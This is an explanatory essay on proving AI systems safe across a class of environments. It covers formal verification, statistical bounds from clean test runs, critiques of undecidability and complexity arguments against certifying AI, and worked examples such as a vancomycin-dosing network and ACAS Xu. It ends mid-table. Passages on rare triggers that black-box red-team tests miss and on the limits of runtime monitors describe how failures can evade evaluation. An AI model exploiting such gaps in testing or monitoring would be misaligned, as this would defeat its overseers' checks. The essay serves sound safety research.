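# Proving that one AI system is safe in every environment

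## What a universal safety claim says, and what testing shows

A universal safety claim is a claim that an AI system never breaks a specified rule, on any input it can receive in any situation of a specified kind. Engineers make claims of this form about computer chips and some critical software, and back them with mathematical proof, a practice known as formal verification. This is hard to do for AI because a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, which often number in the millions or billions. An automatic training process sets these numbers, so no programmer chose each one for a purpose. Developers therefore rely mostly on testing, which means running the network on many inputs and looking for failures.

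Here, a system means one trained model with fixed weights, together with the fixed code that runs it. Retraining the model or editing the code produces a different system, which needs a new safety claim. The environment is whatever supplies the system's inputs and responds to its outputs, such as a patient, a road, a user, or another program.

### The claim and its symbols

Write f for the system. The claim then has this form:

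for every e in E and every x in X(e), P(f, e, x) holds.

An electronic shower valve illustrates each symbol. Let f be a small trained network that takes water temperatures and the bather's dial setting ten times a second and sets the share of hot water. An environment e is one bathroom, including its boiler, its pipes, its bather and the neighbour who flushes a toilet. The environment class E is the set of bathrooms the maker wants to cover, for example all those whose hot supply stays between 50 and 65 °C and whose cold-water pressure never drops by more than half. X(e) is the set of input streams that bathroom e can produce, and x is one of them, such as the readings from one shower. P is the safety property, a precise condition that must never fail. Here, P requires the water leaving the shower head to stay at or below 45 °C.

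A bathroom with a 70 °C supply lies outside E, so a scalding there would not contradict the claim. Widening E makes the claim stronger and harder to prove, while loosening P makes it weaker and easier to prove.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a medical case study, applies the same form of claim to a real network. The team trained a small network to set doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. The class covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg, with body temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts in a stated range, and starting concentrations no higher than the safe limit. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds that limit.

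The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. The claim fixes f before e varies, so a single valve has to work in all the bathrooms. With the order reversed, the claim becomes "for every bathroom there is a valve that works", which an installer could satisfy by tuning a separate valve for each house. The opening definition of safety in Sirman and colleagues' paper, for example, requires only that some list of doses keep the concentration below the limit, and a list of zeros does that. The theorem proved later in the paper replaces "some list" with the list of doses that the controller itself produces, and only this version gives a doctor any information about the controller.

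The two "for every" phrases can sometimes merge. If P concerns a single output of the network, the environment matters only through the inputs it can supply, so a single "for every" over one large set of inputs is enough. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the usual form for a network on its own as "for all z in a set X, P(F, z) holds", where F is the network. When the system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in the shower, merging the two phrases needs an argument to justify it.

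### Passed tests, checked cases and one proof

People who call a system safe may mean any of three things:

- f passed the tests that someone ran.
- f is safe in each environment that someone checked, one at a time.
- One proof covers every environment in E at once. This is a uniform guarantee.

A passed test shows that P holds for one input stream in one environment. Showing that P holds for every x in X(e) takes more work, and the result still covers only the environment e. If E has twelve members, twelve such proofs establish the universal claim, but if E is infinite or too large to check one environment at a time, only an argument that treats e as an arbitrary member of E can establish it.

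Vancomycert's guarantee is universal in some variables and case by case in others. Each check of the network covers all the permitted ages, weights and temperatures, but only one set of constants for how fast a patient absorbs and clears the drug and the volume through which it spreads. The software fixes these constants before the check, although they differ between patients. The mathematical argument built on the check holds for any constants for which the check succeeds, but a patient with different constants needs a new run.

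One counterexample, meaning an environment or input in which the property fails, is enough to disprove a uniform guarantee. But passing on one input doesn't show that the system will pass on another unless some further argument connects them. Testing every input is rarely possible. Even at a size of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^1888 possible images.

Verification tools use this asymmetry directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. Together, the two conditions define a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists, and refutes it by producing one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation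 must supply its counterexample, since anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

Rounding in computer arithmetic complicates even this check. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet its condition exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001 is not penalized, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

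### What a clean run of tests bounds

Passing tests do support a weaker and still useful statement, about how often failures happen. Suppose that each real use of the system ends in failure with probability p, and that a developer draws n test cases independently from the same stream of uses. The probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

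(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without an event would occur less than 5% of the time.

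After a million clean tests, the bound is three failures per million uses, which allows up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. Popular chatbots can reach that scale. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports the company's later user count. At 2.5 billion daily uses, the bound allows up to 7,500 failures a day. To lower it to one failure a day at a billion daily uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

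None of this means that the failures exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when sampling turns up no harmful outputs, the lower bound on their rate is zero. A system that never fails and one that fails twice in a million uses can easily both show no failures in testing.

Small test sets are poor at separating good systems from bad ones when failures are rare. Kaur (2026) shows this for sets of hostile prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model does no harm in 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harm is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that does harm once in every 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and they are clearly useful for common failures. A model that fails once in every 100 prompts has less than a 5% chance of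 passing a test of 299.

Aviation engineers did the same arithmetic decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. The paper also notes that software does not wear out, and that each program is either correct or incorrect against its specification. The randomness in its failures comes from the environment that supplies its inputs. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only for a system together with a particular stream of inputs.

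### When the bound lapses

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template. A model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur gives the standard correction. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, n prompts carry about as much information as 0.29n independent ones. For the million clean tests, this rough adjustment raises the bound from three failures per million to about ten.

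The rule also assumes that the system does not change and that the test length is fixed in advance. A developer who repairs a failure has a new system, so the count of clean tests starts again from zero. Checking the bound repeatedly and stopping when it looks good enough also makes it invalid, though less obviously. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give a bound that stays valid under repeated checking, but on a narrower quantity, the probability that the next use reveals a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. They accept that even an arbitrarily long period of observation may miss some kinds.

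Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad behaviour and found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They used that trend to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. Such forecasts are valuable to a developer, but they depend on the trend continuing, and a bound has to hold even if it doesn't.

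A change in the source of the inputs does more damage than any of these. Call the test distribution Q and the distribution in real use D. The system may fail only on inputs that almost never occur under Q but make up nearly all of D. Kaur uses this case to show that passing every test drawn from Q, however many there are, puts no upper limit on the failure rate under D unless something links the two distributions. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between Q and D, but only if the difference is known. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts roughly three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the prompts may still resemble real attacks.

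An adversary chooses which inputs to send, so testers have no fixed distribution to sample from. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the probability that m random tests all miss a trigger of frequency ε as (1 − ε)^m. If one input in ten million triggers a failure, the probability that a million tests all miss it is about 90%. An attacker who finds the trigger can then send it every time, which makes the failure rate for that attacker 100%. The universal claim avoids this problem because it contains no probabilities. If P holds for every x in X(e), it holds regardless of who picks x or why, provided that the attacker's inputs belong to X(e).

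### Verifiers, single runs and whole courses of events

A verifier is a procedure that tries to certify that a given system has a given property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two standard terms for judging verifiers, soundness and completeness. For safety properties, a sound verifier never certifies an unsafe system, and a complete verifier certifies every safe one. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

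Testing can be treated as a verifier that certifies a system whenever no test fails. It is then complete, since a safe system never fails a test, but not sound. Most proof tools for large networks are sound but incomplete. They never certify an unsafe system, provided their own code and arithmetic are right, but they sometimes fail to reach a verdict on a safe one, an outcome that *FAME* (2026) labels "don't know". For a safety claim, soundness matters more than completeness. The competition's scoring partly reflects this preference, since it awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and gives zero for "unknown".

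What a verifier can prove also depends on what it can examine. A query-only verifier chooses inputs and observes outputs, without access to the weights. A weight-reading verifier reasons from the weights and the code. For example, suppose one unit of a network computes the larger of 0 and 2a − b, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Since 2a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, the output never exceeds 2. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, and no finite list of queries could do the same without an extra assumption about how the unit behaves between them. A weight-reading verifier may still answer "don't know" because its bounds are too loose. If a network computes a − a along two separate paths, a verifier that bounds each path separately will conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

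Finally, P can be an open-loop property, which is a condition on one run of the network from input to output, or a closed-loop property, which is a condition on the whole sequence of events as system and environment act on each other. In its entry for the verifier CORA, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gives classifying a noisy image correctly as an example of the first and steering a car so that it keeps a safe distance over a period of time as an example of the second. For the shower, "whenever the outlet reading passes 44 °C, the valve reduces the share of hot water" is open-loop. This property can always hold and the bather can still get burned, because hot water already in the pipe has yet to arrive.

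Sometimes an open-loop property is strong enough to imply the closed-loop one, as in Vancomycert. Its open-loop condition is that the current drug concentration, plus the most the proposed dose could add, stays within the limit. An automatic verifier checks that the network meets this condition. Sirman and colleagues then prove the closed-loop property by induction on the number of doses, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The induction assumes that the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. Doses are far enough apart that every earlier one has already peaked, so the earlier doses' contributions can only fall from then on. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the open-loop condition keeps the total within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose.

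The theorem as stated has a gap because its total includes only the doses the network has given. If a patient already has vancomycin in the blood at the start, that drug influences the first dose but is then left out of the sum, so the theorem covers less than the total concentration. Adding a term for this initial drug would probably close the gap, since its concentration, like that from earlier doses, only falls.

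## What the impossibility theorems say about one fixed system

Several papers use theorems from logic and computer science to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as safe. Most of these theorems concern a verifier that must give the right answer about every system in a large class, but a universal safety claim concerns one system f and needs only one proof. Some of the theorems still constrain how short that proof can be or which assumptions it needs. None of the theorems shows that a particular trained network has no proof of safety.

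### Rice's theorem and arbitrary programs

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Gives only harmless outputs" is such a property, so no algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe.

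The proof shows that a perfect safety checker could be used to decide whether any given program eventually halts, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can do. For any program M and input i, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on i, and does something harmful if that run ends. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts on i, so a checker that always judged it correctly would also determine whether M halts on i.

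Rice's theorem shows that every checker errs or never answers on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. For any fixed program, either a checker that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Both are useless, but because one of them is right, the theorem doesn't apply to a single program. The program's maker needs a proof that it is safe, and programmers have proved many individual programs correct in languages to which Rice's theorem applies.

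The theorem also allows a verifier that is sound but sometimes answers "don't know". Such a verifier cannot prove some safe programs safe, but a developer can try to build a system that it can prove safe. Melo and colleagues similarly point out that designers can combine parts with proven properties into infinitely many provably aligned systems, and they recommend this over training an arbitrary model and judging it afterwards.

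### Three agents that receive programs

An example shows how much the universal claim can differ from its individual cases. Suppose each environment gives the agent one program, and harm occurs exactly when the agent runs a program that halts. The Runner is an agent that runs any program it receives, and the Refuser is an agent that never runs a program from outside.

The Runner is safe in the environment that supplies M exactly when M never halts. No algorithm can determine for every M whether it halts, so none can determine for every environment whether the Runner is safe there. But the claim that the Runner is safe in every environment is easy to disprove, because the Runner is unsafe in any environment that supplies a program that halts immediately.

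The Refuser is safe in every environment because harm requires the agent to run a received program, and the Refuser never runs one. This proof doesn't depend on what the programs do, so it holds even when nobody can determine whether a program halts. It also doesn't depend on the size of the Refuser's memory. A checker has to be much bigger than the computer it checks only if it works through the computer's possible states one by one, although Melo and colleagues suggest that checking any finite computer takes a much bigger one.

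A third agent, the Checker, is more useful than the Refuser. It runs a program only after verifying an accompanying formal proof that the program never halts. If the proof checker is sound, the Checker is safe in every environment. Undecidability only makes it less useful, because whatever formal system it uses, some harmless programs that run forever will have no such proof, and the Checker will turn them away.

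The distinction matters for a result by Alfonseca and colleagues, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites as a limit on monitoring. The result is that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. A monitor needs such an algorithm if it must block every harmful action and permit every harmless one, but not if it may also block harmless actions.

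### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite worlds

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the finiteness of real computers and their surroundings does not provide a way around Rice's theorem either. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as twenty computers and the relation "is connected to". A first-order sentence makes a statement about the objects using "for every" and "there is", for example "every computer is connected to some other computer". Anyone can check this sentence on the twenty computers by going through them. A sentence is finitely valid if it is true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary sentence,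 whether it is finitely valid. No algorithm can even list all the finitely valid sentences and no others.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run, with a starting state, correct steps and a final halt. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is finitely valid exactly when M runs forever.

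Both the structure and the sentence vary in this theorem. The undecidable problem takes arbitrary sentences as its input, but a developer with one system and one safety property has only one sentence. Gumbau Mezquita emphasizes the structures, accepting that a verifier can check any single one but concluding that a certificate over a bounded domain cannot be universal. Yet many single sentences about all finite structures have easy proofs. For example, if the computers in a finite network are ranked without ties, some computer ranks last. A short induction on the number of computers proves this for every finite network, though it can fail in an infinite one. The vancomycin proof likewise used induction to cover every finite number of doses.

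Gumbau Mezquita wants a verdict on all configurations because a system that rewrites itself might end up in any of them. This problem doesn't arise while the weights and code stay fixed.

### Gödel's theorem and unprovable safety

Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems limit algorithms that handle many cases. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses, can limit what anyone can prove about a single program. If a consistent formal system F includes ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list its proofs, then some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in F, and F cannot prove its own consistency.

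Gumbau Mezquita correctly infers that some true safety properties have no proof in F, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a given system's safety is among them. However, one can write a program whose safety is true but unprovable in F. The program takes a number n, decodes it as text, and checks whether the text is a proof in F that 0 = 1. If it is, the program misbehaves, and otherwise it does nothing. The program is therefore safe on every n exactly when F is consistent. A proof in F that the program is safe would amount to a proof in F of F's own consistency, so if F is consistent, no such proof exists.

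This obstacle depends on the choice of F. Adding the axiom "F is consistent" gives a stronger system in which the safety proof takes one line. Anyone who relies on proofs in F presumably believes that axiom already.

The obstacle also requires infinitely many possible inputs. If a system accepts only finitely many inputs and the property concerns a single run, F can prove the safety of every safe system by calculating each case in turn. The remaining difficulty is practical, because the proof may be far too long for anyone to write.

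Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output obeys the policy". Hasan's theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a program shorter than n could search through the proofs, find the first such x and print it, which would contradict K(x) > n.

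The argument is valid, but the unprovable part is K(x) > n, which Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s can't be proved, whatever P is. P(x) itself may still be provable. Suppose the policy is "the commanded speed is at most 30" and x includes a commanded speed of 25 and a camera image full of random noise. A verifier can prove that x complies by checking that 25 is at most 30, even though nobody can prove that the image is incompressible. Hasan's corollary, that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, is therefore false for any policy that a computer can check case by case.

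### The classifiers at 0.04 and 0.06

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) claims that there is a "statistical barrier" that does not depend on computing power. The main example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never queries that range cannot tell them apart.

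Agarwal turns this into a bound. Suppose that the verifier queries n points. They divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap has width 1/(n + 1) or more. Now place the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds in the middle of that gap. All classifiers with thresholds inside the gap give the same answers to the queries. A sound verifier must reject the misaligned ones in the upper half, so it also rejects the aligned ones in the lower half, which has width at least

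1/(2(n + 1)).

With nine evenly spaced queries from 0.1 to 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, the verifier rejects every aligned classifier with a threshold above 0.

The bound depends on choosing the boundary after the queries. Normally the safety criterion is known before verification starts, and in this example one query at x = 0.05 is then enough. An output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05, so the classifier is aligned. An output of 0 shows that θ is at least 0.05, so rejecting the classifier is a mistake only if θ is exactly 0.05. The proof also fixes all the queries in advance. A verifier that chooses each query based on earlier answers can halve the range of possible thresholds each time, so nine queries locate θ to within 1/512.

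In richer classes, two systems can agree on any finite list of inputs and still differ elsewhere, so no choice of queries removes the barrier for a verifier that can only query the system. The barrier doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights. The classifier's only weight is its threshold θ, so this verifier can compare θ with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the parameters θ, but the proof counts only queries and assumes that two systems with the same answers must receive the same verdict. A verifier that reads 0.04 in one file and 0.06 in the other can give them different verdicts.

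The statistical barrier is half of what Agarwal calls a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. For neural networks, the other half is the computational hardness of verification. That result does apply to weight-reading verifiers, so the trilemma still holds for them if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved. Agarwal also argues that the two barriers are independent and that the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. This is wrong for weight-reading verifiers. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could read the weights of any network built from ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum, and decide any property made up of linear conditions, even over infinitely many inputs.

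Agarwal's experiment raises the same issue. A network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units was trained to output at least 0.5 on a square region. A fast, sound method that computes bounds from the weights certified up to 49% of the region but left 64% or more undecided. Agarwal presents this as confirming the statistical barrier, but the method reads the weights, so a shortage of queries cannot be the cause. Its bounds may simply be too loose, as in the a − a example. The network may also lack the property, since it scored only 95% on a grid of test points. An exact answer is easy to compute, because each unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner.

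### How the cost grows for bounded systems

A network with a fixed input size always finishes its calculation. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has L bits, a checker can in principle run all 2^L inputs, so safety is decidable. In practice there are usually far too many inputs to run. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with fixed context windows and finite precision. Developers build agents by placing such a model in a loop, which can remove the guarantee that the whole system ever stops. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring that guarantee by limiting the number of steps.

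For bounded systems, then, the important question is how much computation a problem takes, and complexity theory describes how that amount grows with the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The class coNP contains the same problems as NP with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

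Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in their proof. The problem takes a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, and asks whether some permitted input produces an output that meets the output conditions. If the output conditions describe harm, such an input is a counterexample to safety. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether the network is safe on every permitted input is coNP-complete.

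Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLU units are on as the certificate for a "yes". Once the list is fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a suitable input or shows that there is none. The bad input itself would be a more obvious certificate, but it is a list of real numbers, and the earlier proof gave no limit on how many digits they might need.

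To show that the problem is hard, the proof translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and a solution makes every clause true. The network has one input for each letter and a few units for each clause, which output 1 if the clause is true, and its final output is the number of true clauses. With three clauses, an output of 3 means that the inputs solve the puzzle. The inputs could also be fractions, so extra units compute

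max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The units that Katz and colleagues used for this purpose let other values through. A fast verifier for all such networks would solve all such puzzles, and Sälzer and Lange show that the difficulty remains even for networks with just one layer and one output.

None of these results shows how hard the problem is for one particular network. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, since k units have at most 2^k on-off lists. This is no practical help for a network with a million units, but it shows that NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows across an infinite family of networks. Gumbau Mezquita's chess example has the same limitation. It uses the ordinary 8-by-8 board to illustrate intractability, but the cited hardness theorem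 is about N-by-N boards as N grows.

If NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then no proof system gives every safe ReLU network a proof of polynomial length, so some safe networks have only extremely long proofs. The theorem doesn't show which networks these are, and a developer who designs a network with verification in mind may well avoid them.

The known results are worse for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention step copies information from the single best-matching position. If accepting a string stands for a harmful output, such a transformer is safe on strings of every length only if it accepts none of them. Deciding whether it accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem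 a computer can solve with exponentially large memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve this problem, even if P = NP.

The difficulty arises because a small transformer can check a very long count. It can verify that a string lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in order, by using attention to compare each number with the one before. If such lists are arranged in rows and it compares the rows as well, it can check the record of a very long computation. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols. No test that anyone could run would find a string the transformer accepts, but the claim that it accepts no string of any length would still be false.

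If the system has a context window of at most N symbols, a string of 10^308 symbols is outside the environment class, and the claim may well be true. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the transformer on it, so the search for one is back in NP when the problem's size includes N. Deployed models use softmax attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of it to later work.

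*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws the strongest conclusions from results of this kind. It considers architectures expressive enough to produce any pattern of yes and no on a given finite set of inputs. Yao turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, which makes verification coNP-complete. A further theorem extends this to small permitted error rates, but only to rates below the smallest error that an unsafe policy can have, which is equivalent to permitting no error. For a formula with m variables, the smallest error is 2^−m if all assignments count equally, so with 100 variables the theorem covers only rates below about 10^−30. Yao nevertheless classes a requirement of one failure in a billion as intractable for any sufficiently complex system. By the 3/n rule, three billion random tests without a failure would support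 that requirement, however complex the system.

The complexity theorems are about the worst network, and an adversary who controls only the inputs cannot make a network harder to verify. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable AI systems seek out edge cases. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the universal claim already covers that input. Großmann, who collects the complexity results to support the view that alignment is unsolvable, says they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

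### A program that waited for the Riemann hypothesis

Proving one fixed program safe can still be extraordinarily difficult. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the numbers that divide n. In 1984 Guy Robin studied the inequality

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. It fails at n = 5040, where the left side is 19,344 and the right side about 19,237. Robin proved, as Morrill and Platt (2018), in *Robin's inequality for 20-free integers*, recount, that it holds for every n above 5040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

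Suppose a program receives a whole number n, checks Robin's inequality with as much precision as it needs, and misbehaves only if n is above 5040 and the inequality fails. The code is only a few lines long, and a verifier that reads the system's weights has all the information about it. Yet proving that the program never misbehaves would mean proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Testing would never have found a fault, because any input that caused one would take more than five terabytes to write down. *On Robin's Inequality and the Kaneko-Lagarias Inequality* (2025) cites earlier work showing that Robin's inequality holds for every n above 5040 up to 10^(10^13.11485), a number with about 13 trillion digits.

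On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the 17-million-line proof was exactly the standard statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Together with Robin's theorem, the proof establishes that the program is safe on every input.

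The proof came much earlier for narrower classes of environments. *A finite arithmetic form of Robin's inequality* (Mishra and Sarkar, 2026) credits a 2007 paper with proving the inequality for all odd numbers above 9. The program was therefore provably safe on odd inputs, an infinite class, 19 years before anyone could prove it safe on all inputs. The proof for all inputs of up to 13 trillion digits, odd or even, was available by 2018.

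## Choosing the states and environments the claim covers

For a program that takes one number, such as the one that checks Robin's inequality, the environment class E is just a set of numbers. For a system that acts on its surroundings, the developer has to decide which variables describe a state, what range each variable has, how finely to divide the ranges, how the environment may move between states, and how long the claim lasts.

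### Why "every environment" is too many

If the safety property concerns consequences, no system satisfies it in every conceivable environment. Suppose a deterministic system f responds to some opening input with output a. We can define an environment that supplies this input and causes harm exactly when the first output is a, so f is unsafe there whatever a is. For the shower valve, such an environment might be a bathroom where a plumber has swapped the hot and cold pipes, so that every move towards cold makes the water hotter.

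The Refuser, which never runs a program it receives, was safe in every environment of its class only because harm in those environments required running a program. A wider class might include an environment where the program controls a patient's ventilator, and refusing to run it would cause harm.

No single system is safe in every environment, even if we exclude environments in which every system causes harm. Suppose environments A and B give the system the same first input. A causes harm if the system's first output is 0, and B causes harm if it is anything else. For each environment, some system is perfectly safe, but no deterministic system is safe in both. A system that chooses its first output at random, with probability q of choosing 0, causes harm with probability q in A and 1 − q in B, so the probability of harm is at least a half in one of them.

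A property of a system's outputs alone can still hold in every environment. For example, the Refuser never runs a received program, whatever the environment, but this doesn't establish whether anyone gets hurt.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that learn from rewards. The class of environments it uses contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the best still obtainable from its current position. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. For an asymptotically optimal agent, any given event then either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach, with probability 1. If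 the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

The proof uses an environment that copies the true one until the agent has carried out some chosen behaviour n times in a certain kind of situation, and then gives maximal reward forever. Before the nth attempt, the agent cannot tell the copy from the true environment. If it stopped after n − 1 attempts while the situation kept recurring, it would never get the maximal reward in the copy, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. This holds for every n, so the agent must keep repeating the behaviour forever. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to 0 as k grows.

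This argument doesn't apply to an agent that stops exploring, but such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, which may at some point calculate that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Some agents may therefore still be safe, but the theorem shows that a developer cannot demand near-best performance in all computable environments and also expect the agent to stay safe and capable in a dangerous one.

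Much of the theory of learning agents avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Restricting E to such environments is a poor choice for a safety claim because it excludes every irreversible harm, such as a plane crash.

### Operating domains

Engineers limit E by stating an operating domain, the conditions under which a guarantee holds. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance calls for evidence that a trained model behaves stably across its whole domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to write such a domain for a collision-avoidance network. One lists ranges for the network's inputs, and the other covers conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time.

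Christensen and colleagues use the input ranges and treat the two as equivalent for their purpose, which is to show that a network reproduces a table of advice. The pilot's reaction time doesn't affect whether the network matches the table, but it would matter for a claim that aircraft never collide, because a late turn changes the aircraft's path.

Language-model agents meet a much wider variety of situations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's domain as a certified subset of the world states it could reach. The conditions for being in the domain cover the physical layout, the sensors, the context (such as time of day and occupancy), the authorisations in force, and social rules such as privacy. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. One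 room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot may not go there. A dim corridor is inside the domain only if the robot stays below a speed limit. Once the robot leaves the domain, all the guarantees that depend on being inside it lapse.

These guarantees bound probabilities rather than prove a claim about every case. The same kind of domain could define E for a universal claim if each condition had an exact test. Such a test is easy to write for a light level or a speed, but much harder for a privacy rule.

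### Seven numbers for two aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a practical example of these choices. It advises an aircraft to turn when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes near. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table.

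The system has seven inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took their ranges from the training of the networks:

| Input | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
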